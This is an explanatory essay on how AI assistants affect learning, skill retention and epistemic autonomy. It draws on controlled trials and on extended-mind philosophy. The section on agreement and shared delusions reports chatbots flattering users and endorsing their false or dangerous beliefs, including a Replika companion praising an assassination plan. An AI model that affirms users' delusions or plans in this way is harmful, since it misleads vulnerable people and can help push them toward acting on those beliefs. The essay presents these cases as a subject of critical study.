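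Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from using AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Both groups could search the web, but only one could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and 205 returned about a week later for a second.

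The table shows the results of the tests taken without AI. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. A negative effect size means the people who had used AI did worse.

| Trial | People analyzed | AI group compared with control group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Nearly 1,000 across all groups | Grades 17 percent lower | Not given here |
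| Liu and colleagues, fractions | 305 | 57% solved, compared with 74% | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with earlier test | 585 | 71% solved, compared with 77% | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% solved, compared with 89% | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | 211 | 7.2 percentage points higher | +0.28 |
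| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 205 | 3.9 percentage points higher | +0.21 |

The result from a week later is less certain than the same-day result. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7 percent of the time. But the same-day result may be inflated, because students who had used AI broke the rules more often during that test. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the rules, the same-day effect fell to 0.15. They found no rule-breaking a week later.

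Other studies found small gains or no difference. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people with less education kept a modest part of their improvement after losing the assistant, and that earlier AI use harmed neither them nor people with more education. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 117-person trial by Fan and colleagues that compared people who had ChatGPT's support with people who did not. ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues also found that AI helped people while they had it, but detected no later benefit or harm.

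Contractor and Reyes averaged the effects in 14 other studies and got a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This is evidence against the view that AI generally prevents learning. But many studies in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to someone like Ruth, who uses an ordinary assistant and just wants the answer.

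### Why some people learn and others don't

The trials differ in which work the assistant took over. In the trials by Bastani and Liu and their colleagues, a person who copied an answer skipped the kind of problem that was on the test. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly used AI to explain concepts. They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and the test covered the facts and ideas they had read about.

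The time people spend learning also matters. Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent almost the same amount of time learning, whereas in Melumad and Yun's experiment the people who used AI spent less time than those who used Google. Contractor and Reyes also describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues of secondary students in China, in which the loss in exam scores from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. An assistant may therefore do less harm if people spend the time it saves on further study.

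Several trials compared people who used the same assistant in different ways. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61 percent of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. This suggests that asking for hints is harmless, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89 percent, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although neither group used AI. People who turn down help probably differ from others in ways that the earlier test did not detect.

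Shen and Tamkin had the same problem, with even smaller groups. They watched recordings of the programmers working and sorted the ones who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
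| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The last group's high score comes from just two people. Still, the table suggests that programmers can learn when an assistant writes the code if they then make sure they understand it.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using AI, as Bastani and colleagues did. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, encouraging people to learn with the AI, rather than have it do the work, raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. So the way people use an assistant seems to matter, though encouraging them to learn with it is not always enough.

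### Skills lost, skills never learned and general decline

Cash and colleagues distinguish effects that people often conflate when they worry that AI is making them stupid. A person can lose a skill by not practicing it, or fail to acquire one because the AI does the practice. Both differ from a decline in the basic abilities that almost every task requires, such as holding several things in mind or focusing on one thing among many. If Ruth once made budgets alone and now finds it difficult, she has lost a skill. If she has never worked out an argument about a deposit by herself, she may not be acquiring one.

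The trials with students and programmers mostly concern skills that people were still learning. The main evidence that people lose skills they already have comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Cash and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors whose clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the tool.

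That is a fall of about a fifth in a skill that can save lives. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the tool. The patients or the working conditions might also have changed, so Cash and colleagues say only that the tool may have caused a loss of skill.

Satellite navigation poses a similar problem. In *A new kind of cognitive tool*, Kelly and Burkell (2025) cite a review which found that people who use satellite navigation more tend to know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. The review concludes that the influence goes both ways, because people who are bad at finding their way also use navigation more. Kelly and Burkell worry most about new drivers, who may never learn to find their way. They note that people had similar fears about calculators, but that there is little evidence calculators made students worse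 at arithmetic.

Cash and colleagues think basic abilities, such as memory and attention, are probably less at risk from offloading than skills are. Programs that train these abilities improve performance on the practiced tasks but rarely on others. If practice can't raise basic abilities, a lack of practice may not lower them much. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since an ability can be hard to improve and still easy to damage. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and that nobody yet knows what years of offloading will do, especially to young children.

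A loss of persistence would also affect more tasks than the loss of one skill. Liu and colleagues let people skip problems, and people in the AI group skipped more after losing the assistant. The skip rates were 20 percent compared with 11 percent in the first trial, and 8 percent compared with 1 percent in the reading trial. In the improved fractions trial, they were 10 percent compared with 7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder.

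That could make Ruth give up sooner on many kinds of problems. But the pay of people in these trials did not depend on their answers, so they had nothing to gain from persisting, and they may have been annoyed that the assistant had disappeared. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and on the same kind of problem, so we can't tell whether the effect would last until the next day or extend to other tasks.

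Longer studies are mostly observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those who had qualified for major contests. The study suggests these contestants used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. They may also have been more determined from the start.

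### Surveys and brain recordings

Surveys have found that people who use AI more score lower on critical thinking, and knowledge workers report making less effort when they use it. The correlation does not establish that AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who dislike hard thinking may be more likely to use AI. The workers' reports may accurately describe how the work felt, but they do not measure skill, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out.

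People are also poor judges of how AI affects their performance. Contractor and Reyes asked students without AI how much it would have improved their score on the second test. On average, they expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had used AI guessed much better. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2025 study in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. Ruth could easily be wrong about whether her assistant has made her better or worse at budgeting.

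Brain recordings don't depend on people's opinions, but the samples can be small. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study, recorded brain activity during essay writing. Liu and colleagues include it among studies with small samples, which make it hard to tell a real difference between groups from ordinary differences between people. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger planned trial that will measure brain activity and pupil size in 160 students as they write with or without ChatGPT.

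Unlike a later test, such measures can show how hard people work during a task. But offloading is meant to reduce effort, so lower effort doesn't show a loss of ability. A person who adds up a bill with a calculator also works less hard, and may be just as good at arithmetic the next day. To show a loss of ability, researchers would have to test people again without the assistant, which Chen and colleagues do not plan to do.

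### Why removing the assistant does not settle the matter

Clark and Chalmers expect a coupled system to become less competent without its outside part. The students studied by Bastani and colleagues did much better with the chatbot and then did badly without it. Their performance fell in two ways, but neither shows that the chatbot had been part of their minds.

First, they lost the advantage they had during practice. As in Gertler's sidewalk example, this shows only that they had depended on the chatbot, so embedded cognition and the extended mind thesis predict the loss equally well.

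Second, the students did worse than those who had never had AI. Clark and Chalmers's remark does not predict this, because it compares a person who has a tool with the same person after losing it. The students probably did worse because they had copied answers instead of practicing. They would have missed the same practice if an older brother had done their homework, whether or not he was part of their minds.

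A person can also lose a resource without ending up less capable than before they had it. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had used AI knew more afterwards than students who had not. The assistant could still have been part of their minds while they worked, since Clark and Chalmers never say that an extension must weaken what is inside the head.

An extension also doesn't have to be good for the person. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) note that philosophers have mostly discussed cases in which the mind and the tool work well together, a tendency critics call harmony bias. They argue that AI can complement a learner, for instance by giving feedback, or replace the learner. On their view, a student's mind could extend into an AI system that keeps the student from learning. Evidence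 of harm therefore doesn't count against extension, though it is relevant to Ruth's epistemic autonomy.

A better experiment would first remove the effect of missed practice. Researchers could recruit people who had budgeted with their own assistants for at least six months and people who had always budgeted alone. They would give the first group extra practice without AI until both groups did equally well unaided. They would then test the first group with their own assistants and with unfamiliar ones that were just as accurate and had the same facts about each person's finances.

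If people depended on their assistants only because they had missed practice, the extra practice would remove the dependence, and it would not matter which assistant they used. If they did clearly worse with an unfamiliar assistant and recovered as soon as they got their own back, they would depend on a way of working they had developed with their own assistant. This would be evidence of close coupling, but people who work with a trusted colleague might show the same pattern. The result would be equally compatible with embedded cognition and the extended mind thesis.

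To separate those two views, researchers would have to study how people treat what the assistant provides, as well as how they perform. Cash and colleagues ask whether people will mistake AI's output for their own thinking. Researchers could test this by having Ruth work on a budget with the assistant and asking her a week later which figures she had proposed. They could also secretly change a figure in the assistant's record and see whether she reacts as she would to a slip of her own memory or to someone else's mistake.

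Researchers could then compare two models of Ruth's behavior. One would treat Ruth and her assistant as a single system, applying the same rules to figures she remembers and figures the assistant retrieves. The other would treat the assistant as a source whose advice she weighs. If the first model predicted her choices, errors and confidence better across many tasks, there would be less reason to consider embedded cognition the simpler view. Its defenders could still reply that Ruth had merely learned to treat an outside source as she treats her memory. No measurement of her performance could make them give up that reply, because they disagree with Clark and Chalmers about what makes a process hers.

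## Epistemic autonomy

Even if a thinking process belongs to Ruth, someone else may control what she believes. She would then lack epistemic autonomy, the capacity to use one's own judgment to form, check and revise beliefs and to decide whom to rely on.

### Governing one's own thinking

Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) distinguishes self-governance (regulating one's own thinking) from self-reliance (doing without other people's intellectual work). Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, imagines someone who takes the most demanding ideas of Hume, Kant and Emerson literally. She trusts nobody uncritically, lets nobody guide her reasoning, and makes sure other people's opinions don't shape her. This makes her as independent as a person can be, but it cuts her off from most knowledge. Carter concludes that an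 autonomous person has to rely on others and on technology, but not so much that she loses the ability to direct her own thinking.

Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, considers the term "autonomy" misleading, because thinking well means thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word. According to the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy*, Carter and Levy published a book in October 2026 whose subtitle describes independence as a myth. Their joint project suggests that relying on others is less of a problem for facts than for values. Ruth gives up little autonomy by letting her assistant tell her when a train leaves, but more by letting it decide how much she should do for her sister.

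In *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, Lu, Chen and Wei (2026) say that people keep their autonomy if they can still determine when AI help is appropriate, evaluate what it gives them, and regulate how far it takes part in their thinking. By this definition, Ruth could ask even 50 questions a day and remain autonomous if she would notice the answers getting worse and change her habits.

### Whether relying on an assistant is self-reliance

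The extended mind thesis seems to offer Ruth a simple defense. Inga doesn't lose autonomy by relying on her memory, because her memory is part of her. If Ruth's assistant is part of her mind, then she too is relying on herself when she relies on it, and her autonomy should be as safe as Inga's.

But relying on part of oneself protects autonomy only if nobody else controls that part. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine that someone changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while he sleeps. If the notebook is part of his mind, as the extended mind thesis implies, the intruder has changed one of his beliefs. The next day Otto relies only on himself, yet he goes where the intruder wants. Counting the notebook as part of his mind makes the intrusion more serious without making him more autonomous.

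Treating an AI system as part of the user's mind can also shift blame onto the user. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant whose AI system turns out to discriminate between candidates. The developer seems responsible if the system is only a tool, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the decisions came from her own thinking and she seems responsible for them. By the same reasoning, an architect deserves credit for a building she designs with software. But Coeckelbergh (2025) doubts that people can be responsible for beliefs shaped by influences beyond their control. If Janet could not have discovered the bias, it would be unfair to blame her just because the system was part of her mind. The developer could still be responsible, as the intruder is for Otto's wasted trip.

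Carter uses an example from the philosopher Michael Lynch to help explain what autonomy requires beyond extension. Lynch imagines a society where people have used brain implants for generations to look things up by thought alone. When a disaster destroys the network, losing the implants is like going blind. Carter argues that these people had a problem even before the disaster, because they had let their other ways of finding things out decay and could judge whether the implants were reliable only by relying on the implants.

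In another example, someone visiting a new town picks an activity from a menu of five search results, then follows an automatic suggestion to learn more about it. She thinks her preferences directed the search, although designers had already narrowed her choices. Ruth could make the same mistake if her assistant offered her three ways to pay her landlord and none to dispute the charge. Carter acknowledges that every choice is framed in some way, but frames built into technology often serve other people's purposes.

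Carter says the people in both examples lack "cognitive ownership" of the resource. They have no good reason to think it's reliable, or don't understand how it influences them. If Lynch's people kept other ways of checking their implants, they could depend on them heavily and still direct their own thinking. The visitor could do the same if she learned how menus steer her and how to resist them when they conflict with what she wants. Carter therefore thinks even extreme dependence on technology can be part of being autonomous.

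Carter suggests that a rough idea of what a resource does reliably may sometimes be enough for ownership. This seems too weak when a company can change the resource at any time, because Ruth's idea of it may be out of date. She also needs a way to notice the change.

That way of noticing must itself be independent. Carter's later book, *Autonomous Knowledge*, argues that knowledge requires autonomy as well as justification. Tweedt, in *Autonomous knowledge*, explains this as requiring that knowledge come from the person and not from an external device that compels it. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, says the book's bold new idea is that neither autonomy nor justification guarantees the other. If the device in TrueTemp's head were part of his mind and also controlled how he judged its temperature readings, he would in one sense be relying on himself, but he could never discover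 a fault. Ruth would be in a similar position if she asked her assistant to check its own answers and had no other way of judging them.

Extension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. Otto's notebook can be part of his mind while an intruder controls its contents, in which case Otto is not autonomous. A patient who chooses a doctor for good reasons, and would leave if the treatment went badly, is autonomous even though the doctor is a separate person.

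### Resources that serve someone else

Intruders are unusual, but many people use resources whose owners have interests of their own. Philosophers call a resource scaffolding when it changes how much mental work a task demands. In Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding*, scaffolding is hostile if it changes a task in ways that undermine the user's interests and serve someone else's, and if the person who benefits influenced how it works or where it is. A badly designed calendar that wastes Ruth's time isn't hostile just because a rival at work benefits, but it is if the rival recommended it for that reason.

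Timms and Spurrett's main evidence comes from casinos. Gamblers repeatedly decide whether to continue, and the casino earns more if they keep playing. Casinos therefore record each bet, how fast a player presses the buttons, and when the player takes breaks. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system to predict each player's "pain point", the loss at which that player would stop. An employee would arrive with vouchers shortly before the player reached that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits directly to the machine.

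Slot machines can also mislead players about the odds. Early machines had mechanical reels that players could watch to learn roughly how often each symbol came up. In later ones, a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player would expect to hit the jackpot once in 8,000 spins (20³). But if the machine draws from 64 hidden positions for each reel, one of them the jackpot, the player will hit it once in 262,144 spins (64³). A player who uses the reels to estimate the chance of winning will therefore greatly overestimate it.

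The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that hostile scaffolding is a serious problem. Sterelny argues that sharing a resource tends to keep it reliable, and that exploiting people through their tools would probably cost more than it earned. Casinos are a counterexample to the argument about cost. AI assistants may also weaken the argument about sharing. Millions of people use the same assistant, but each sees only their own conversations, so Ruth can't easily find out that her answers differ from her neighbor's.

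The casino evidence doesn't show that AI assistants are hostile. If Ruth's assistant accidentally gives her an outdated rule, the answer is wrong but not hostile. It would be hostile if, for instance, a company that manages rented flats had paid for advice that discouraged tenants from disputing charges. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on such harms, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) affirm that outside resources also make significant positive contributions to people's thinking.

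### Agreement and shared delusions

An assistant can reinforce a user's mistake without anyone intending it. The user states a belief, the assistant treats it as true and adds detail, and the user takes the reply as support. The next message starts from a stronger version of the belief. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes an exchange in which Osler asked Claude how to retrieve an inheritance that Osler's mother was supposedly hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and suggested talking to the mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer.

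Osler argues that people can hallucinate with AI, meaning that a false belief or memory can develop across the user and the system. The error can start with the system. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot to remember his favorite places in New York. The chatbot adds a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", and perhaps generates a picture of him there. Otto then searches Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember. Osler considers the delusion to be Otto's distorted remembering, to which the chatbot contributes, and not just the false sentence on his screen.

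In the other version, the error starts with the user. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For weeks he had discussed his plans with Sarai, a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan "very wise". An assessment after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis.

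Osler thinks Chail used Sarai as a tool to store and develop his plans, much as he could have used a journal, but also treated it as a companion whose approval mattered. People normally use others to check what is real, for instance by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. Sarai seemed to give Chail that kind of confirmation, though its replies were based only on what he told it. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Osler suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that Sarai's approval may have made Chail's beliefs feel shared and so helped lead him to act on them.

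Chatbots and cults can both confirm someone's delusions, but a person has to find a cult first. Osler points out that a chatbot is always at hand and tends to agree with its user. Osler describes a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false reality. These cases show that such conversations occur, but they can't establish how common they are or whether the same people would have become delusional anyway.

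There is better evidence that assistants agree too readily, including Huang and Zhang's trials and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But Huang and Zhang measured models' answers, not how months of conversation affect users' beliefs.

An assistant that agrees too often could mislead Ruth. Suppose she suspects that her landlord is cheating her and puts the chance at 50 percent. If her assistant would agree with her 95 percent of the time when her suspicion is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong, its agreement should raise her estimate only to 54 percent (0.95/1.75). If she treats the assistant like a frank friend, who would agree 90 percent of the time when she is right and 20 percent when she is wrong, she will raise her estimate to 82 percent (0.90/1.10).

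### Personal profiles and commercial interests

The memory that helps Ruth's assistant write in her style could also help somebody persuade her. A record of past conversations may reveal which arguments move her, when she is tired, and which worries she returns to, so a persuader could use it to choose what to say and when. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company, Mass Analytica, that promises to keep its users' data anonymous but trains a system on it to predict which types of voters are easiest to influence. The company then uses the system on some of the same people. Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the system needs only the patterns in the data.

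A profile can also make it harder for someone to change, even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In another of their examples, a person goes on a diet, but an AI system that has learned the person's old habits keeps offering takeaway meals. The system may eventually adapt, but until then it makes the diet harder to keep.

The evidence on assistants is indirect. OpenAI's memory tests show that ChatGPT can often follow a user's preferences, but not that it can use stored information about the user to change their mind. Casinos have used detailed records to influence customers, but deciding to keep gambling is not much like forming a political opinion. A direct test would have the same assistant argue for the same claim with and without a person's profile, then measure the change in belief immediately and some weeks later.

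A company can also profit by changing the answers themselves. Osler recounts an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes, in which Otto keeps a list of favorite places in an app. After an upgrade, the free version shows him the city's ten most popular places instead. He goes on trusting the list, without knowing that the company's commercial policy now determines where he walks.

Companies also have a subtler incentive to keep people talking. Osler doubts that they will discourage personal conversations, since these build the trust that leads people to use AI for more of their lives. This is a prediction based on incentives rather than a finding about any company's conduct. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after four days, so commercial interests can also favor correction, at least when users notice the problem and complain. Those interests are less likely to lead to correction when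 users get no feedback. Ruth would soon abandon an assistant that made her miss trains, but she might never discover that its advice about her deposit favored someone else.

### Many people with the same answers

A popular assistant could make its users individually better informed but worse at correcting each other. Suppose five friends vote on a factual question, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which is right 90 percent of the time, and vote for the answer it gives them. Each friend is now more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time, because when the assistant is wrong, all five friends are wrong.

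In Cicek and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT repeated some errors every time, which suggests that many users would get the same errors. The study didn't examine what people believed afterward. An assistant doesn't always give everyone the same answer, though, and real friends are not fully independent.

In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) links the problem to a habit of asking AI for one more explanation or comparison without ever deciding or producing anything. Clear answers make people feel informed faster than they learn, and Adhikari suggests that the habit also makes a research community's ideas less diverse. The paper offers this as a framework for future studies and has no data on how common the habit is.

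Shared sources can also be better than private ones. Clowes and colleagues note that Wikipedia is reliable partly because many readers see the same page and can correct it. Ruth's conversation has no other readers to correct it, but if the assistant cites a public page and she opens it, she benefits from other people's corrections.

### How assistants can improve judgment

An assistant can also make people more autonomous, because they can only weigh reasons they know about. Before Ruth wrote to her landlord, she had not thought to distinguish between damage and aging paint. Once she understood the distinction, she could apply it herself, even against her own case. A tenant who could afford a lawyer might already have had that advantage.

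Experiments support part of this argument. Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more when they could ask AI to explain concepts, and Bastani and colleagues found that an AI tutor that gave hints avoided the harm caused by an ordinary chatbot.

These experiments measured knowledge and skill, which autonomy requires, but not autonomy itself. A student could learn a great deal from an assistant and still accept whatever it says next. In a 2018 article on education, Carter describes the value of intellectual autonomy as a "freedom to achieve", which suggests asking what people can later do with what they learned. Researchers could test autonomy more directly by giving people new evidence against an assistant's answer and seeing whether they revise their beliefs without its help.

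Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring autonomy. They developed a Chinese-language questionnaire about how well people regulate AI's role in their thinking. People who scored higher were more likely to say they used AI to support their own thinking while staying involved. But both measures were self-reports, and the correlation can't show that using an assistant this way improves anyone's judgment.

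Outside tools can also help people carry out their own plans. Clowes and colleagues point to people who record their sleep or exercise and use the results to change their habits. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, planning, reflection and self-regulation are central to human agency, and a device could be part of how someone does these things. Ruth's budget may be an example if she sets the goals and can understand why the assistant proposes a cut.

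### Remedies and the conditions they change

The main remedies affect different parts of Ruth's relationship with her assistant. Some would strengthen the case that the assistant is part of her mind, and others would weaken it.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main benefit | Effect on the case for extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, editable memory | Access and past endorsement | She can find and remove false or intrusive entries. | Stronger, unless she rereads the entries before every use |
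| Pinned versions | Whether the same assistant is available | The provider can't change the model unnoticed. | Stronger |
| Stated uncertainty | Automatic endorsement | She learns which answers to doubt. | Weaker for doubtful answers |
| Prompts to think first | Typical use and ease of access | She has an opinion of her own to compare. | Weaker if the prompts are frequent |
| Practice without the assistant | Her ability to check it | She can notice faults and manage without it. | Little change if she practices separately |

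Visible memory helps most against hidden profiles. Once Ruth has approved an entry, it resembles something Otto wrote in his notebook, and she can later accept it without thought. But a readable list is useful only if it is complete, and ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details. It also omits whatever else the company infers from her conversations.

Some philosophers also think companies should keep other people out of any resource that is part of someone's mind. Clowes and colleagues argue that, to learn which files qualify, a company would have to study how each person uses them, which would invade the privacy it was trying to protect. A company could avoid this by giving every user the same protection, whether or not their files are part of their minds.

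Pinned versions protect Ruth from unannounced changes, but they also preserve mistakes. Vold and Hernández-Orallo argue that if an AI system is part of someone's mind, its maker must not update it without informed consent. Clowes and colleagues reply with the example of an app that gives false basketball facts because of a bug. Its users expect accurate facts and would hardly object to a fix. A reasonable compromise would be to let Ruth keep a version for a fixed period, tell her what each new version changes, and make exceptions for urgent corrections. This would protect her from surprises, but not from commercial influence that was already in the version she kept.

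In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) recommend that AI systems justify their answers, indicate uncertainty and draw on varied sources. They also argue that people should think of AI as part of the self. These proposals are compatible only if a person can regularly question a part of the self, which Clark's conditions don't easily allow. If Ruth's assistant attached reasons and warnings to every train time, she would treat it less like her memory and gain little in accuracy. Warnings on answers about her deposit would be less of a problem, since she should already be checking those.

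Prompting Ruth to think first can keep her from accepting the assistant's opinion before she has formed her own. But if she then types her opinion into the conversation, a model that agrees too readily may repeat it. She would do better to write down her answer privately, ask a neutral question, and compare the assistant's answer with her own. Adhikari also recommends explaining things in one's own words and setting a time limit. Comparing the answers seems to matter, because in Ngai and Gilbert's memory game, predicting their own scores helped players only if they also saw the results.

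Practice without the assistant comes closest to what Carter recommends for Lynch's implant users, because it preserves an independent way of checking. It can also prevent some loss of skill. Ruth could draft one month's budget alone and compare it with the assistant's, without checking every figure in the other months. If the two budgets differ, she will have to find the error, and until she does, she can't treat the assistant's figures as things she already knows.
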